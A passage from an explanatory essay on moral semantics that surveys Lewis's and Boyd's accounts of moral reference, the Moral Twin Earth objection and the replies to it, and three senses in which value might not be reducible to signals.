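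A worse possibility is that nothing fills the role well. For Lewis, the term then names nothing, like "the moon of Venus", though it still has a meaning because people know what it would name if the story were true. Either all the terms in a story name something or none do, so if folk morality were mostly false, "right", "good" and "fair" would all name nothing.

Boyd's theory allows for more false beliefs. Most people have probably believed that moral laws come from God. Even if they were wrong, he argues, they could still have been fairly reliable judges of human needs, just as biologists learned a great deal about anatomy while attributing it to divine design. His theory is vulnerable instead to the possibility that friendship, freedom and the other goods undermine each other in most circumstances, in which case there would be no cluster for "good" to refer to.

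### Moral Twin Earth

Both theories face an objection that McPherson counts as one of the two most influential semantic challenges to realism about norms. It adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", so their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. If we say water is H₂O and they say it isn't, we aren't disagreeing, because we are talking about different liquids.

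Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, ask what happens if the word is "good". Suppose humans, after ideal reflection, would all settle on a theory that judges actions by their consequences, while Martians would settle on one based on duties. Suppose also that the property regulating the Martians' use of their corresponding word differs from the one regulating ours. On Boyd's theory, the two words then refer to different properties. If a human says it would be right to punish an innocent man to prevent a riot and a Martian says it wouldn't, both could be correct.

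This seems wrong. Humans and Martians who learned each other's languages would translate each other's moral words and argue about what to do. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) points out that we have no such sense of real disagreement in the case of water, which suggests that moral terms don't work like terms for natural kinds. Horgan and Timmons call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a term's meaning so closely to one group's use that it turns real disagreements into misunderstandings.

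Horgan and Timmons think the same problem may arise on Earth. Putnam believed in public welfare spending, while a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, considered it morally wrong. Both had thought carefully about it. If further reflection would only have led them to different theories, Boyd's account seems to imply that they were talking past each other.

A theorist could avoid building any particular moral theory into the meaning of "right" by using only platitudes that everyone accepts, for example that people ought not to do what is wrong and that right actions contribute in some way to human flourishing. Horgan and Timmons reply that such platitudes are too weak to single out one property. So an account of "right" that is detailed enough to fix a target will give different targets to communities with different moralities, while one that is general enough for everyone to share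 may not fix a target at all.

### Replies to the objection

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* argues that the objection overlooks part of Boyd's theory. On that theory, a word refers to a property only if the property influences how people use the word and their use tends to become more accurate about the property. So the human and Martian words may refer to the same thing even if different properties influence their use. This is a fair correction, but Horgan and Timmons could change the example so that each community becomes steadily more accurate about its own property. The reply would then have to show that this is impossible or that the two properties are the same.

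*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) suggests that moral terms are regulated by a normatively significant kind of thing, not a kind that matters for scientific explanation. People defer to chemists about what water is, but they revise their views of what is good when their moral theory changes. Humans and Martians could then be talking about the same thing, since both would be trying to find what is normatively significant. The drawback is that moral reasoning has to determine which kinds are significant. Observation can inform that reasoning, but no measurement could replace it.

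Jackson and Pettit hope that reflection will lead people to a single "mature folk morality", but they admit that it may lead to several. Some apparent disagreements would then be merely verbal, because people would mean different things by the same moral terms. They argue that every theory has to allow for this, because whether an English speaker's "morally good" means the same as a Croatian speaker's "moralno dobro" is an empirical question. People whose moralities share most of their clauses could still have real disagreements on many issues.

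This is more convincing for English and Croatian than for humans and Martians. The objection is that these particular words seem to share a meaning even though their speakers would never agree, and anyone who denies that they do needs to explain why they seem to. Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for analytic naturalism, the family of theories that includes Jackson and Pettit's.

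*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman, 2014) offers an Aristotelian reply based on the philosopher Peter Geach's view that "good" depends on the noun it goes with, so that what makes a knife good differs from what makes a doctor good. If Geach is right, the standards for a good human and a good Martian could differ while "good" kept a single meaning. This reply works better for evaluating a life than for the riot case, where both speakers are judging the same punishment.

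Jorn Sonderholm has also questioned the intuition, arguing that people's reactions to Moral Twin Earth are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons dispute this in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Survey evidence suggests that competent English speakers' intuitions about natural-kind terms vary more than the original contrast with water allows. That weakens the contrast, but it doesn't explain why humans and Martians would seem to disagree.

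The objection has less force against theories of one person's values. If one diner values eating ant larvae and another doesn't, they aren't contradicting each other, and nobody expects a theory to make them agree. But a version of the problem remains when one community uses "what Bob values" to mean what he would enjoy and another uses it to mean what he would endorse on reflection. They could end the argument by using two terms if they only wanted to predict Bob's mood, but if they are deciding whether to bring him cake, they seem to disagree about something that new terms wouldn't settle.

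### Three ways of not being reducible

The claim that values "can't be reduced" to signals may mean any of three things. The weakest is that value isn't identical to any one signal, such as pleasure. A stronger claim is that value isn't any function of the signals, whether a weighted sum or a more elaborate formula. The strongest is that value isn't a natural fact of any kind, a view associated with the philosopher G. E. Moore that concerns moral goodness in particular.

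| View | Is it one signal? | Is it a function of the signals? | Is it a natural fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is pleasure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value is a weighted sum of signals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value is whatever fills a role | Only if a signal fills the role | Only if such a function fills the role | Yes |
| Goodness is Boyd's cluster | No | No | Yes |
| Goodness is non-natural | No | No | No |

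The conditional answers in the table matter because pleasure might turn out to fill the role best. That value is pleasure would then be a discovery about the world, like the discovery that X is Plum. A hedonist and a follower of Lewis could agree that value is pleasure but disagree about whether evidence could have shown otherwise.

There is an argument that no function of the signals can define a person's values. Suppose two women say, choose and feel exactly the same things about bread tonight, but one has coeliac disease that hasn't yet caused symptoms. If bread is bad for her and harmless for the other woman, any function of tonight's signals must be wrong about at least one of them, because it gives the same output for both. The argument assumes that their values depend on facts they don't know, which a defender of actual preferences would reject.

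The claim that value isn't a function of the signals also depends on what counts as a signal. A blood test would distinguish the two women. If every physical fact counted as a signal, the claim would mean that natural facts don't fix value, which is much harder to defend. Even a formula that always gave the right answer wouldn't necessarily define value. Horgan and Timmons make this point about moral terms, which could apply to exactly the same human actions as some natural property without referring to that property.

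The arguments about heat, roles and clusters do not support the claim that goodness is non-natural. Boyd thinks goodness is probably a physical property even though it has no definition in the vocabulary of physics. Moral Twin Earth, if it succeeds, counts against certain accounts of how moral words refer to natural properties, but Horgan and Timmons conclude from it that moral realism should be abandoned, not that non-natural properties exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* notes that philosophers struggle to say what makes a property natural, and that some appeal to whether it can cause or explain anything.

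As Jackson and Pettit point out, nearly everyone accepts that two actions can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Even if goodness were a non-natural property, it would therefore follow a pattern in the natural facts, and someone who knew the pattern could use ordinary observations to predict what is good. Jackson and Pettit think Moore's view has difficulty explaining how anyone could have learned the pattern, or known that other people were using "good" for the same property.
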